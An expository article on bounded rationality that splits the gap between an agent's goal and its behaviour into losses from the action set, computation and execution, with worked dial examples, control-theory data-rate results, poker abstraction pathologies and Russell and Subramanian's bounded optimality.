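# How limited computation and limited actions separate an agent's choices from its goals

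## Goals, choices and the sources of the gap

In decision theory and computer science, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a foraging bird or a chess program. Theories of choice usually start from an agent that takes the best action for its goal, given what it knows. Real agents fall short of this because they have little time to think and finite memory, can take only certain actions, and sometimes carry out those actions inaccurately. The economist Herbert Simon proposed the study of agents with such limits under the name "bounded rationality". Some of the errors these limits cause average out over many attempts, but others recur in the same direction, and an observer who mistakes a recurring error for a preference will get the agent's goal wrong.

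### Agents, programs and goals

Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) uses an automated mail sorter as its example of an agent. The machine scans the address on a letter and either routes the letter to a bin or rejects it. These options are its action set, the actions it can carry out at a given moment. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that assigns actions to situations, such as "letters with this postcode go in that bin". A program is what runs on the machine and produces its behaviour. The difference between a policy and a program matters because programs take time to run. If the sorter is still working on one letter when the next arrives, the machine jams, however good its answer would have been.

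Utility is a number that measures how well things have gone. Russell and Subramanian define it over the whole history of the world's states. They use it to specify the designer's problem, and the agent need not contain any representation of it. For example, a sorter could score very well on a utility function that appears nowhere in its code.

An agent's internal goal is the objective that its own decision process represents and tries to advance. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) distinguishes this goal from the designer's for reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn from experience to collect a numerical reward. In the paper's set-up, the designer has one reward function and the agent has another. The agent's goal is to maximize its own reward, however that reward was defined. Most research assumes that the two functions are the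 same.

### Three places where value goes missing

The gap between goal and behaviour is the value of the best conceivable action minus the expected value of what the agent does. "Value" means expected utility under the agent's internal goal, given the information it has.

Suppose an agent has to set a dial, and its goal is the setting 0.37. Its loss is the squared distance from 0.37. The dial has only the positions 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The nearest is 0.25, which is off by 0.12 and gives a loss of 0.0144. This is the loss from the action set, and more computation cannot reduce it because the dial has no better position.

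If the agent misjudges and picks 0.5, it is off by 0.13 and loses 0.0169. The additional 0.0025 is the loss from limited computation, because a better position was available and the agent did not find it. Even a small error can cause this. An agent that calculates distances to one decimal place gets 0.1 for both positions and cannot tell which is nearer.

The agent may also fail to carry out the action it selected. Suppose it selects 0.5, but one time in ten the dial moves on to 0.75, where the loss is 0.1444. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.0169 + 0.1 × 0.1444 = 0.02965, which is 0.01275 more than the 0.0169 it would have lost at 0.5. This difference is the loss from execution, the value lost because the action produced differs from the action selected.

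In general, write a* for the best conceivable action, b for the best available one, s for the one the agent selects and e for the one that it produces. With V for value and E for an average over whatever is random,

V(a*) − E[V(e)] = (V(a*) − V(b)) + (V(b) − E[V(s)]) + (E[V(s)] − E[V(e)]).

The brackets on the right are, in order, the losses from the action set, computation and execution. The equation is true by construction, since the intermediate terms cancel. Separating the losses helps identify which remedy would work. For example, more thinking time won't reduce the loss caused by a dial that is too coarse.

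The loss from execution can be negative. If the agent had slipped from 0.5 down to 0.25, the slip would have improved the result. The loss from the action set depends on which actions one counts as conceivable. For a dial, these are clearly all the numbers between 0 and 1. For a person who wants to be across town, the answer is much less clear, because one can always imagine a faster way to travel. The other two losses do not depend on what one counts as conceivable.

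A close precedent in machine learning is *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007), which expresses a learning system's excess error as the sum of three terms. Approximation error arises because the best possible prediction rule lies outside the family of rules the system considers. Estimation error arises because the system sees only a finite sample of data. Optimization error arises because the system stops searching before it finds the rule that best fits the sample. The approximation term resembles the loss from the action set, and the optimization term resembles the loss from computation. Estimation error has no counterpart in the dial example, because the agent there has all the information it needs.

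Bottou and Bousquet also show that such terms can add up and still depend on one another. In their problem, a larger family of rules lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error and takes longer to search. Similarly, giving the dial 1,001 positions, spaced 0.001 apart, removes the loss from the action set for a goal of 0.37, but it also gives the agent more positions to compare.

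Research on skill in sport separates choosing a target from hitting it. *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains* (Nieves-Rivera and Archibald, 2024) models a darts player or a baseball pitcher with a decision-making component that chooses a target and an execution component that adds a random perturbation to it. An observer sees where the dart lands but not the target, so a bad throw may come from a bad choice or from poor execution. One earlier method estimated execution skill from the rewards a player collected, but it assumed that the player always chose targets perfectly and failed for players who did not.

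*A Markov process approach to untangling intention versus execution in tennis* (2021) models a shot's landing point as a draw from a normal distribution and uses a single factor to widen or narrow the spread. The player's intentions stay fixed as the spread changes. This separates intention from execution in the model, although a player who knows that her shots scatter may do better to aim somewhere else.

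### Systematic and random gaps

A gap is systematic when it recurs in a predictable direction, and random when it averages out over repeated attempts. The standard way to separate the two is to split expected squared error into squared bias plus variance. Bias is the distance between the agent's average result and the target, and variance is the spread of individual results around that average.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply the split to language models. They run a fixed model many times on the same task. They call the share of its error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". A share of 0 means the model errs the same way every time, and a share of 1 means its errors have no consistent direction. They point out that one can define bias only relative to a target. For the dial, that target is 0.37.

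Here are four agents with that same goal and the same five positions.

| Agent | Loss from action set | Loss from computation | Loss from execution | Total | Bias squared | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sets 0.25 | 0.0144 | 0 | 0 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 | 0 |
| Always sets 0.5 | 0.0144 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0169 | 0.0169 | 0 |
| Sets 0.25 or 0.5 by coin toss | 0.0144 | 0.00125 | 0 | 0.01565 | 0.000025 | 0.015625 |
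| Selects 0.5, slips to 0.75 one time in ten | 0.0144 | 0.0025 | 0.01275 | 0.02965 | 0.024025 | 0.005625 |

The agent that always sets 0.25 does as well as the dial allows, and its error is entirely systematic because the setting is 0.12 too low on every attempt. Every goal between 0.125 and 0.375 yields this same setting, so the setting is always too low for goals above 0.25 and too high for goals below it. If many agents have goals spread evenly over that range, their errors cancel in the average, even though each agent's own error is systematic.

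The coin-tossing agent's average setting is 0.375, which is almost exactly right, but it loses more than the agent that is always wrong by 0.12. Nearly all of its error is variance. It could be the agent that computes distances to one decimal place and tosses a coin when they tie. If it took the higher position instead, it would set 0.5 every time and its error would be entirely systematic. The same limit on computation can therefore produce either variance or systematic error, depending on what the agent does when its computation doesn't settle the choice.

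The loss from the action set is not the same as bias, and the other two losses are not the same as variance, because the three losses are divided by where the agent loses value rather than by whether its error repeats. In the table, the coin-tossing agent loses 0.0144 to its action set but has almost no bias. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) makes a similar point about approximation error and bias in machine learning, which are alike in quality but are not the same quantity.

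Averaging repeated attempts reduces variance but not bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from OpenAI's model o4-mini on a test of scientific reasoning, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias did not change. But averaging requires several attempts whose results can be combined. If ten coin-tossing agents each had a dial and a machine averaged their outputs, the result would be close to 0.375. A single agent with a single dial has to settle on one setting, and Hägele and colleagues note that actions in the world mostly do not allow a reset.

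### False belief, weakness of will and the wrong goal

Three other failures look like this gap from outside and have different causes.

In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin. Williams holds that the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, but that if he does, he acts rationally relative to his false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes a nearly identical case, in which a person has a subjective reason to drink but no objective one. The man's gap, as defined above, is zero because he took the best action given the information he held. The line between lacking information and failing to process it is not perfectly sharp. If he had smelled the petrol but not realized what it was, the loss would count as computational.

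Weakness of will is free, intentional action against one's own judgement of what is best overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives Donald Davidson's conditions for it: the agent does one thing intentionally, believes that an alternative is open, and judges that it would be better, all things considered. J. L. Austin's example is a diner at High Table who calmly takes two segments of an ice-cream bombe cut into one segment per person. If he judges that he ought to take one, he has already worked out the answer, he could take just one, and he does not take the second by accident. If the loss from computation were defined by subtraction alone, it would include his lapse, since he chose something worse than the best available action. His lapse is excluded because the loss from computation covers value lost because an agent fails to find or store the better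 action, and he had found it.

Some philosophers deny that such cases exist. R. M. Hare argued that a person who fails to do what he says he ought to do either could not do it or does not really hold that he ought. If Hare were right, weakness of will would reduce to sources of the gap already listed. A person who is psychologically unable to resist has fewer actions available than he appears to, and a person who only professes a standard has a different goal from the one an observer attributes to him. Both things happen, but Austin's diner does not seem to fit either description.

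The third failure is a badly specified goal. Suppose the dial's designer wants 0.37 but types 0.73 by mistake, and the agent sets 0.75. The agent loses 0.0004 by its own goal and 0.1444 by the designer's. Only the first loss is part of the gap between the agent's goal and its choice. Better equipment hardly reduces the second, since an agent whose dial could reach 0.73 exactly would still lose 0.1296 by the designer's measure. Hägele and colleagues divide bias in the same way, into the average deviation of a model's behaviour from its training objective and the deviation of that objective from the intended one. They worry that where designers specify objectives poorly, the second deviation would come to dominate the error as models become more capable.

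### A represented objective or a fitted one

All of this assumes that the agent has a goal apart from its choices, which the term "utility" does not guarantee. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, distinguishes a mentalistic reading, on which utilities are psychologically real, from a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent an agent's preferences. Philosophers typically hold the mentalistic reading and economists the behaviouristic one. Okasha prefers the mentalistic reading for describing how agents choose, but argues that work on how they ought to choose requires the behaviouristic one. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, defends the behaviouristic reading, even for those who want to explain choices in everyday psychological terms.

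Whether the gap exists depends on what we mean by preference. If preference is whatever choice reveals, there is "no gap between what an agent chooses and what he prefers", as Buchak (2009) writes in *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review of José Luis Bermúdez's book of that name. For example, the agent that always sets 0.5 does so because it misjudges the distances, but an economist who fits a utility function to its behaviour can put the peak at 0.5. By that function, the agent loses nothing.

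A defender of the fitted reading can partly answer this by giving the agent dials with more positions and observing what it chooses. A function fitted to all of the agent's choices may then peak near 0.37, which would at least show how much the agent loses by having only five positions. But the choice of 0.5 when 0.25 was available would still count as a preference for 0.5, or else as an inconsistency that no single function fits. It could not count as a mistake, because that requires an objective that the agent represents and that its choice failed to serve. A chess program that scores positions with an explicit formula has such an objective. A mail sorter with no utility function in its code may not, and anyone who says it falls short of its goal is probably comparing its behavior with its designer's goal.

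## When the intended action is not available

An agent can know its goal exactly, compute perfectly and never slip, and still fall short because it cannot take the action it needs. A dial with five positions loses 0.0144 on a goal of 0.37 for this reason alone. The same argument applies to any agent with a limited repertoire:

1. At any moment, the agent can choose among only finitely many actions that differ in their effects.
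2. Across the situations it may face, its goal requires more different responses than that.
3. So at least two situations that require different responses get the same one, and in at least one of them the agent does something other than what its goal recommends.

Suppose the dial's target changes from day to day among 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The dial has only five positions, so at least two of the six targets must share one. The nearest position to both 0.4 and 0.6 is 0.5, so the agent misses by 0.1 whenever the target is either one.

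The first premise is safe for digital machines, since a controller that outputs a 16-bit number has exactly 65,536 settings. It is less obvious for bodies, because a hand can stop a smooth knob anywhere. But if the hand wavers by a hundredth of a turn, two settings much closer together than that give nearly the same spread of results and hardly count as separate actions. The limit then causes a loss from execution instead.

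### Four objections

Often the difference between two responses does not matter to the goal. A heater that has to keep a room between 18 and 22 degrees may need only "on" and "off", although the weather outside varies without limit. An agent that only has to get within 0.1 of its target needs just five positions (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) to cover every target between 0 and 1. The second premise therefore has to be about the number of responses that differ in how well they serve the goal, not the number of situations the agent might meet. The premise is then false for many everyday goals, and for others it is true but the differences are so slight that little is lost.

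An agent can also combine its actions over time. A keyboard with about a hundred keys can produce any English text. A bacterium that can only swim straight or tumble to a random new heading still makes its way towards food. An agent with four actions has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of ten moves. If the goal concerns only the final result, combining actions often makes up for having few of them, because the agent can treat a whole sequence as a single action. This works much less well if the goal also depends on how long the sequence takes or what happens on the way. It also fails if errors grow while the agent is still working through the sequence.

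An agent cannot do better by randomizing than by choosing its best available option, because the expected utility of a random choice is an average over the options in the mixture. The coin-tossing agent from the earlier table has almost the right setting on average but loses more than the agent that always sets 0.25, and it would still lose more if it adjusted the odds to make the average exactly 0.37. Matching the average does help if only the total counts, as with a drug that builds up in the body. Even then the agent doesn't need randomness, because 13 doses of 0.25 and 12 doses of 0.5 average exactly 0.37.

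Finally, tools enlarge the set of available actions. A person who cannot reach a shelf can fetch a ladder, and a language model with a calculator can do sums that it would otherwise get wrong. A good enough tool can make the second premise false. But if the goal has a continuum of possible targets, a larger finite set still leaves gaps, and the argument applies again with a smaller loss. Tools also take time to fetch, and they add to the options that an agent has to compare. People usually evaluate only some of their options (their consideration set), so a tool may reduce the loss from limited actions but offset part of that gain by increasing the loss from limited computation.

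### The size of the loss

The argument can be sound and its conclusion trivial, so it is worth calculating how much an agent loses. Suppose that the settings of a dial are a distance D apart and that targets are equally likely to fall anywhere between the lowest setting and the highest. The target is then never more than D/2 from the nearest setting, and every distance from 0 to D/2 is equally likely. The average square of such a distance is one third of the square of its maximum:

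mean squared error = (D/2)² / 3 = D²/12.

Engineers call this quantization error. With five settings on the interval from 0 to 1, the spacing D is 0.25 and the mean squared error is 0.0052. With nine settings, D is 0.125 and the error is 0.0013, so halving the spacing removes three quarters of the error. With 65,536 settings, the error is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which is too small to matter for almost any goal.

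These are averages over targets, and the error for a particular target can be much larger or smaller. For the target of 0.37, the squared error is 0.0144 with five settings, nearly three times the average, but only 0.000025 with nine, because one of the nine is at 0.375. Moving the five settings to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 lowers the mean squared error from 0.0052 to 0.0033, because no setting is then at the edge of the range, where it would have targets on only one side.

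A dial with more settings is worse for some targets if it drops any of the old settings. An agent with a target of 0.25 loses nothing when its dial has five evenly spaced settings from 0 to 1, because 0.25 is one of them. With six evenly spaced settings, the nearest is 0.2, and the agent loses 0.0025, the square of the distance to its target.

Even an agent with many available actions can lack one close to the action it intends. A robot arm with seven joints and ten settings for each joint has ten million combinations. If each joint's target is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the settings are 1/9 apart and each joint has a mean squared error of 0.00103. The seven errors add up to 0.0072, which is more than the error of the single dial with five positions. To halve the spacing, the arm needs 19 settings per joint and about 894 million combinations, too many for an agent to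 compare one by one in the time it has.

Some limits on an agent's actions cause errors in only one direction, whereas errors on a dial can fall on either side of the target. Suppose a walker can move only north, south, east or west and wants to reach a point one kilometre east and one kilometre north. The straight line is 1.41 km long, but the shortest route the walker can take is 2 km, which is 41% longer. Even if the walker zigzags so finely that the path looks like the diagonal on a map, the eastward steps still add up to one kilometre and the northward steps to another.

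If the walker can also move diagonally, the route to this destination is no longer than the straight line. The worst destinations are now those halfway between two of the eight directions. In general, the greatest ratio of walking distance to straight-line distance is 1/cos(θ/2), where θ is the angle between neighbouring directions. With four directions, θ is 90 degrees and the extra distance is at most 41%. With eight, θ is 45 degrees and the maximum is 8%, and with sixteen it is 2%. Averaged over all headings, the extra distance is 27% with four directions and about 5% with eight. A perfect map and unlimited planning time would not reduce these figures. The extra distance also does not cancel out over many trips, because no route is shorter than the straight line.

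### Keeping an unstable system near its target

The costs so far have been modest, and they shrink steadily as the agent gets more actions. They can be much worse in a system where errors grow if nobody corrects them, such as a broom balanced on a palm. A simple model of such a system is

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

Here x(t) is the signed distance from the target at step t, u(t) is the agent's input, and w(t) is a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1. Without input, any error doubles at every step. The agent sees x exactly but has to choose u before it learns w. If it could choose any number, it would choose −2x, which cancels the doubling and leaves only the latest disturbance, so it would never be more than 0.1 from the target. That error is not part of the gap, because the agent could not have known the disturbance in advance.

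Suppose the agent has only two inputs, −0.3 and 0.3. It starts exactly on target, where both are equally good, and chooses −0.3. A disturbance of −0.1 takes it to −0.4. From then on it chooses 0.3, which pushes it toward the target. If the disturbance stays at −0.1, the next positions are −0.6, −1.0 and −1.8, and the error keeps growing.

Changing the values of the two inputs would not help. Suppose that some pair of inputs could keep x within a fixed range forever, whatever the disturbances. A position is safe if the agent can stay in the range from there, and L is the total length of all the safe positions. The agent uses one of its two inputs at each safe position, so it must use at least one of them on positions with a total length of L/2 or more. One step doubles that length to at least L, and adding the input shifts all these positions by the same amount. The disturbance can then move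 each of them by up to 0.1 either way, which increases the total length to at least L + 0.2. All of these new positions must also be safe, but the safe positions have a total length of only L, so this is a contradiction and no pair of inputs works. The proof holds however the agent chooses between its inputs, so more memory or thinking time would not help either.

With three inputs, each can serve a third of the safe positions, and the requirement becomes 2L/3 + 0.2 ≤ L. This gives L ≥ 0.6, or 0.3 on each side of the target. The inputs −0.4, 0 and 0.4 achieve it. If x is between −0.1 and 0.1, the agent uses 0, and doubling takes x to between −0.2 and 0.2. If x is between 0.1 and 0.3, doubling takes it to between 0.2 and 0.6, and the input −0.4 brings it back to between −0.2 and 0.2. The input 0.4 does the same when x is between −0.3 and −0.1. Adding a disturbance of at most 0.1 then keeps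 x within 0.3 of the target.

Four inputs, at −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, hold x within 0.2 by the same reasoning. The smallest error bound that k inputs can guarantee is 0.1/(1 − 2/k), which is 0.125 with ten inputs and approaches 0.1 as k grows. With two inputs the error has no limit. A third input limits it to 0.3, and further inputs bring only small improvements.

An agent can stay within its guarantee and still never settle at its target. Suppose an agent has three inputs, follows the rule just described and faces no disturbance. If its target is 0 and it starts at 0.08, it moves to 0.16, −0.08, −0.16 and back to 0.08, and repeats this cycle forever.

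### Counting messages instead of inputs

Control theorists usually study a slightly different limit. They suppose that a sensor observes the system and sends the controller one of M messages at each step, and that the controller can then apply an input of any size. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) show in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that if errors grow by a factor a at each step, the minimum number of messages the controller needs is the whole-number part of a, plus one. For a = 2 this is three messages, which agrees with the count above. Two messages are enough for any factor from 1 up to but not including 2, and Kostina and colleagues note that many realistic systems fall in that range.

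A fixed set of k inputs is a special case of this set-up, because the sensor could send the name of the input to use. Anything impossible with k messages is therefore impossible with k inputs, but the reverse is not true. The difference matters when a disturbance is unexpectedly large. If the agent has inputs −0.4, 0 and 0.4 and such a disturbance pushes x past 0.5, the system doubles the error to more than 1, while the strongest correction and the most helpful ordinary disturbance together remove only 0.5. The error then grows at every step, and the agent cannot recover.

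A controller with few messages but unlimited inputs can recover. When a is below 2, the scheme of Kostina and colleagues usually uses its single bit per step to report whether x is positive or negative, and the controller pushes the other way by an amount based on its current bound for x. Occasionally, the sensor uses the bit to report whether x is still within that bound. If it isn't, the controller stops pushing and tests larger and larger intervals until it finds x again. Memory and sequences of messages make up for having only two messages at a time, as the objection about sequences suggests, but the controller also needs inputs large enough to bring x back from wherever it has gone.

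The general result is the data-rate theorem. A linear system can have several independent directions of motion, and its eigenvalues are the factors by which deviations in those directions grow or shrink at each step. The theorem puts the required rate of information, R, in bits per step, at

R > the sum of log₂|λ| over all eigenvalues λ with |λ| > 1.

Directions in which errors shrink on their own do not add to the number of bits required. For example, a system with eigenvalues 2, 3 and 0.5 requires more than log₂ 2 + log₂ 3 = log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits per step. The model above has only the eigenvalue 2, so it requires more than one bit per step. Two inputs supply exactly one bit, which is not quite enough, and three supply about 1.58.

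In *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates* (2005), Nair and Evans asked how low the data rate can be while some method of coding and control can still stabilize a system with random disturbances. Their scheme varied the number of possible messages over time, so the average rate did not have to be the logarithm of a whole number. *Feedback control under data rate constraints* (2007), a survey by Nair, Fagnani, Zampieri and Evans, covers the trade-offs between the data rate and other aims of control, such as how soon a system reaches its target region and how far from the target it eventually stays.

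*Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, by Nair, Evans and colleagues, proves the same bound for smooth nonlinear systems near the point where the controller wants to hold them, and it makes the reason for the theorem easiest to see. The inequality holds exactly when 2ᴿ is greater than the product of the growth factors. At each step, the region where the system might be expands by a factor equal to that product, and the messages can divide the region into an average of 2ᴿ parts. If the region expands faster than the messages divide it, the controller's uncertainty grows forever. Nair and colleagues place no limit on the controller's computation, so a faster processor would not lower the bound.

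The theorem gives a condition for stability, but a stable system can still be in the wrong place. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) notes that a system can remain predictable while following the wrong path after a fault. The paper also cautions that the rate at which a nonlinear system's errors grow is not necessarily the data rate the system requires. For the narrower task of keeping a system inside a chosen set, as in the example with three inputs, researchers use a measure called invariance entropy. *Numerical over-approximation of invariance entropy via finite abstractions* (2020) describes it as the smallest average data rate above which a controller can keep the system in the set.

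W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety is an older and simpler rule that covers a single round of disturbance and response. If different disturbances lead to different outcomes whenever the agent gives the same response, then the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. With 12 disturbances and four responses, the agent must use some response for at least three disturbances, so there are at least three outcomes. To get the same outcome every time, the agent would need 12 responses.

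The assumption about outcomes often fails in practice. A building with thick walls stays at nearly the same temperature on a mild afternoon and a hot one, so its heating system can respond to both in the same way. Ashby's law also covers only one round, whereas in an unstable system any error left over from one round grows before the next. The data rate required by the data-rate theorem therefore depends on the growth factors, and an agent that makes only small errors in each round can still lose control.

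### When finer actions are nearly as good

When an engineer replaces a continuous control with one that has finitely many settings, enough settings can make the loss negligible. *Quantized Stationary Control Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Saldi, Linder and Yüksel, 2013) gives conditions under which this is true. In a Markov decision process, an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action, incurs a penalty and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. Saldi, Linder and Yüksel take any policy that uses the continuous set of actions and replace each action with the nearest one in a finite set. Under their conditions, the new policy's penalty approaches the original's as the finite set becomes finer.

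This requires three main conditions when the agent discounts future costs. The original set of actions must be compact, which for a set of numbers means that it is bounded and includes its endpoints. A small change in the action must cause only a small change in the immediate cost and in the probabilities of what happens next. The cost of a single step must also have an upper limit. The unstable system above fails this last condition if its cost is the squared distance from the target, because that distance can grow without limit.

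Continuity also matters. Suppose a safe opens only when the dial is at exactly 1/√2 of a full turn. Because 1/√2 is irrational, a dial that divides the turn into equal steps never reaches it. Finer steps can bring the agent closer to the right setting, but the safe stays shut. *Near Optimality of Quantized Policies in Stochastic Control Under Weak Continuity Conditions* (2014) seeks similar results under a weaker form of continuity for the probabilities, but such a safe would still be a problem.

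Saldi and colleagues also bound the loss. If costs and probabilities change at most in proportion to the change in action, then with k actions in d dimensions the loss is at most K(1/k)^(1/d), where K does not depend on k. Halving this bound takes twice as many actions for an agent that controls one dial, but 2⁷, or 128, times as many for an agent that controls seven joints. K grows steeply as the agent gives more weight to the distant future, because small differences in its actions have longer to affect where it ends up.

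They give an example in which the loss shrinks at this rate and no faster, so the bound's rate cannot be improved in general. The loss in that example is the distance between state and action. The squared losses in the dial example shrink faster, because a squared loss changes very little close to the target. The number of actions an agent needs therefore depends on the shape of its goal as well as on the number of dimensions.

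### A poker counterexample

New actions cannot make an agent worse off if it keeps all its old ones and always finds the best action. Poker programs show why finding the best action is essential. Full-sized poker has too many situations for a program to solve directly, so researchers build a smaller game, called an abstraction, in which players can use only a few bet sizes or cannot tell certain cards apart. The program solves the smaller game and plays the resulting strategy in the real one. Researchers had generally assumed that a more detailed abstraction would produce a stronger strategy.

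Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, tested this assumption on Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck, small enough to solve exactly. In the version with flexible betting, each player has 12 chips and 12 possible bet sizes, from a quarter of the pot to everything the player has left ("all-in"). For each abstraction, they computed an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could gain by changing only their own. They then measured each strategy's exploitability in thousandths of a chip per hand. Exploitability is how much more than the value of the game an opponent would win if they knew the strategy and could use every bet size.

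| Bet sizes modelled for the player | Bet sizes modelled for the opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| All-in | All-in | 238.0 |
| Pot, all-in | All-in | 246.2 |
| Pot, all-in | Pot, all-in | 373.3 |
| All 12 | Pot, all-in | 390.4 |
| Half pot, pot, twice pot, all-in | Half pot, pot, twice pot, all-in | 94.0 |
| All-in | All 12 | 5.7 |
| Pot, all-in | All 12 | 2.8 |

When both players could only go all-in, the resulting strategy lost up to 238.0 per hand. Adding a pot-sized bet for the strategy's player alone raised this maximum loss to 246.2, and adding it for both players raised it to 373.3. With four bet sizes for each player, the maximum loss fell to 94.0.

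Waugh and colleagues explain the effect with a much smaller game. The row player chooses A or B, the column player chooses a, b, c or d, and the table gives the row player's winnings.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose the row player's program models only action B for itself and only action c for its opponent. It plays B, which wins at least 5 in the real game. If A is added to the model, the program switches to A, because A wins 8 against c and B wins only 5. But a real opponent can play d, and then the program wins nothing. Adding A led the program to exploit a weakness that existed only in its model of the opponent.

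A program that modelled the whole game would choose randomly, playing B with probability 8/9 and A with probability 1/9. This guarantees about 5.33 on average, more than either action guarantees alone. Randomizing did not help with the dial because the target was fixed, but it helps here because the opponent can respond to the strategy.

The extra bet sizes did not increase the loss from the action set, because the player could still have used the all-in strategy. The program did not choose that strategy because it solved the wrong game, so the additional loss comes from computation. Waugh and colleagues prove that giving the player more actions cannot increase exploitability if the program models everything the opponent can do, and the last two rows of the betting table are consistent with this. In large poker games, however, it is usually infeasible to solve a model that includes all of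 even one player's options.

A program with a short list of bet sizes also has to interpret bets that are not on it. If the pot is four chips and the opponent bets five, the program may treat this as a bet of four. It then gives the same reply in two situations that require different ones, and continues with a wrong count of the chips in the pot. An opponent can cause these errors on purpose by choosing bets that are not on the list.

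These results could have been bad luck, because a game may have many equilibria and the solver returned only one for each abstraction. Waugh and colleagues checked this in a version of the game with fixed bets, where the abstractions grouped cards instead of restricting bets. The exploitability was 272.2 when neither player could tell a jack from a queen in their own hand, but when both could tell all three ranks apart, even the least exploitable equilibrium was at 357.7. However, they also report that the program that solved the largest abstraction had, roughly speaking, won the annual computer poker competition each year. More detail seems to have helped in practice, although it wasn't guaranteed to.

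## Doing as well as a given machine can

A poker program that solves a simplified version of the game loses value to limited computation, but perhaps no program on the same computer could have played better. In that case, changing the program would not reduce the loss. To separate avoidable from unavoidable loss, we need a standard that takes the machine into account. Russell and Subramanian compare four standards for an intelligent agent and argue for the last, which they call bounded optimality.

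### Four standards of rationality

Suppose a letter with a smudged postcode reaches the mail sorter, and the next letter will arrive in three seconds.

A perfectly rational sorter immediately sends the letter to the bin with the highest expected utility. It must instantly draw every conclusion the visible marks support, but it doesn't have to know what is under the smudge.

A calculatively rational sorter eventually picks the bin that was the right choice when it started thinking. If that takes forty seconds, the machine will have jammed long before. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess program that finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) notes that calculative rationality requires only that the computation be possible in principle, however many resources it takes.

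A metalevel-rational sorter finds the best combination of computation and action for this particular letter. It might examine only the digit that distinguishes the two most likely bins. The standard assumes that finding this shortcut takes no time.

Of all the programs its hardware can run, a bounded-optimal mail sorter runs the one that does best on average over all the letters it will receive. That program may still do badly on a particular letter, such as a smudged one.

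To state this formally, let an agent function f assign an action to every possible history of observations. It specifies an action at every moment, and the action can be "nothing yet". A machine M can run a finite set of programs, L(M), and running program l on M produces the agent function Agent(l, M). The feasible functions are the ones that some program produces:

Feasible(M) = {f : f = Agent(l, M) for some l in L(M)}.

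Write V(f) for the expected utility of f over the environments the agent may face. A perfectly rational agent has the function with the highest V among all functions. A bounded-optimal agent has a program l* with

V(Agent(l*, M)) ≥ V(Agent(l, M)) for every l in L(M).

The difference in value between the perfect function and the bounded-optimal program is the loss from limited computation that no reprogramming can remove. If an agent loses more than that, there is a better program for the same machine. These definitions work whether V measures the designer's goal or the agent's own.

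### Computable but too late

In chess, the agent function that always makes the best move in time is computable but not feasible on an ordinary computer. It is computable because the game is finite, so a program that examines every possible continuation would eventually find each best move. But under tournament rules a player whose clock runs out loses, and on an ordinary computer this program would still be considering its first move when its time expired. The agent function it produces is therefore "do nothing until the clock runs out". The best function is not feasible because no program on that computer can produce its moves by the time they are due.

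Limited memory rules out even more functions than limited time does. A computer with eight megabytes has 2²⁶ bits, so it can hold at most 2^(2²⁶) different programs. Suppose an agent sees a black-and-white picture of 27 pixels and has to answer yes or no. With 2²⁷ possible pictures and two possible answers to each, there are 2^(2²⁷) possible policies. For every policy that fits in the computer, about 2^(2²⁶) do not, a number with some 20 million digits.

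Unlike a faster processor, more memory changes this count, because a table with one answer for each picture takes up 2²⁷ bits, or 16 megabytes. But each additional pixel doubles the size of the table, so with 100 pixels it would need more than 10³⁰ bits.

Limited memory causes a serious loss only if the goal requires many different responses with little pattern to them. Nearly all of these policies are patternless lists of answers that nobody would want, while the policy "yes if more than half of the pixels are black" takes a few lines of code. Even for a patternless policy, the computer can store almost half of the table and guess the rest, which gets about 75% of all the answers right. A similar count shows that for nearly all such policies, no program of that size can get more than about 89% right.

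### Thinking against a deadline

Russell and Subramanian find the exact bounded-optimal programs for a simple type of machine. The machine has several decision procedures, each with a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward for acting on its recommendation. A program is a list of procedures to run in order. When the deadline arrives, the machine acts on the recommendation of the best procedure that has finished.

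In their example, the procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within ten seconds. If the machine runs all three in order, the first finishes after 2 seconds and the second after 7. The third would finish after 14 seconds, which is always too late. The probability that only the first has finished by the deadline is 0.5, and the probability that the first two have is 0.3. The program is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the machine runs only the best procedure, it has an answer by the deadline with probability 0.3, so the program is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

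The advantage here comes from avoiding the slow procedure, since the five-second one alone is also worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A sequence can do better than any single procedure if the quickest one is good enough. If the quickest procedure had a quality of 0.4, running the first two in order would be worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35, while the best single procedure, the quickest, would be worth 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

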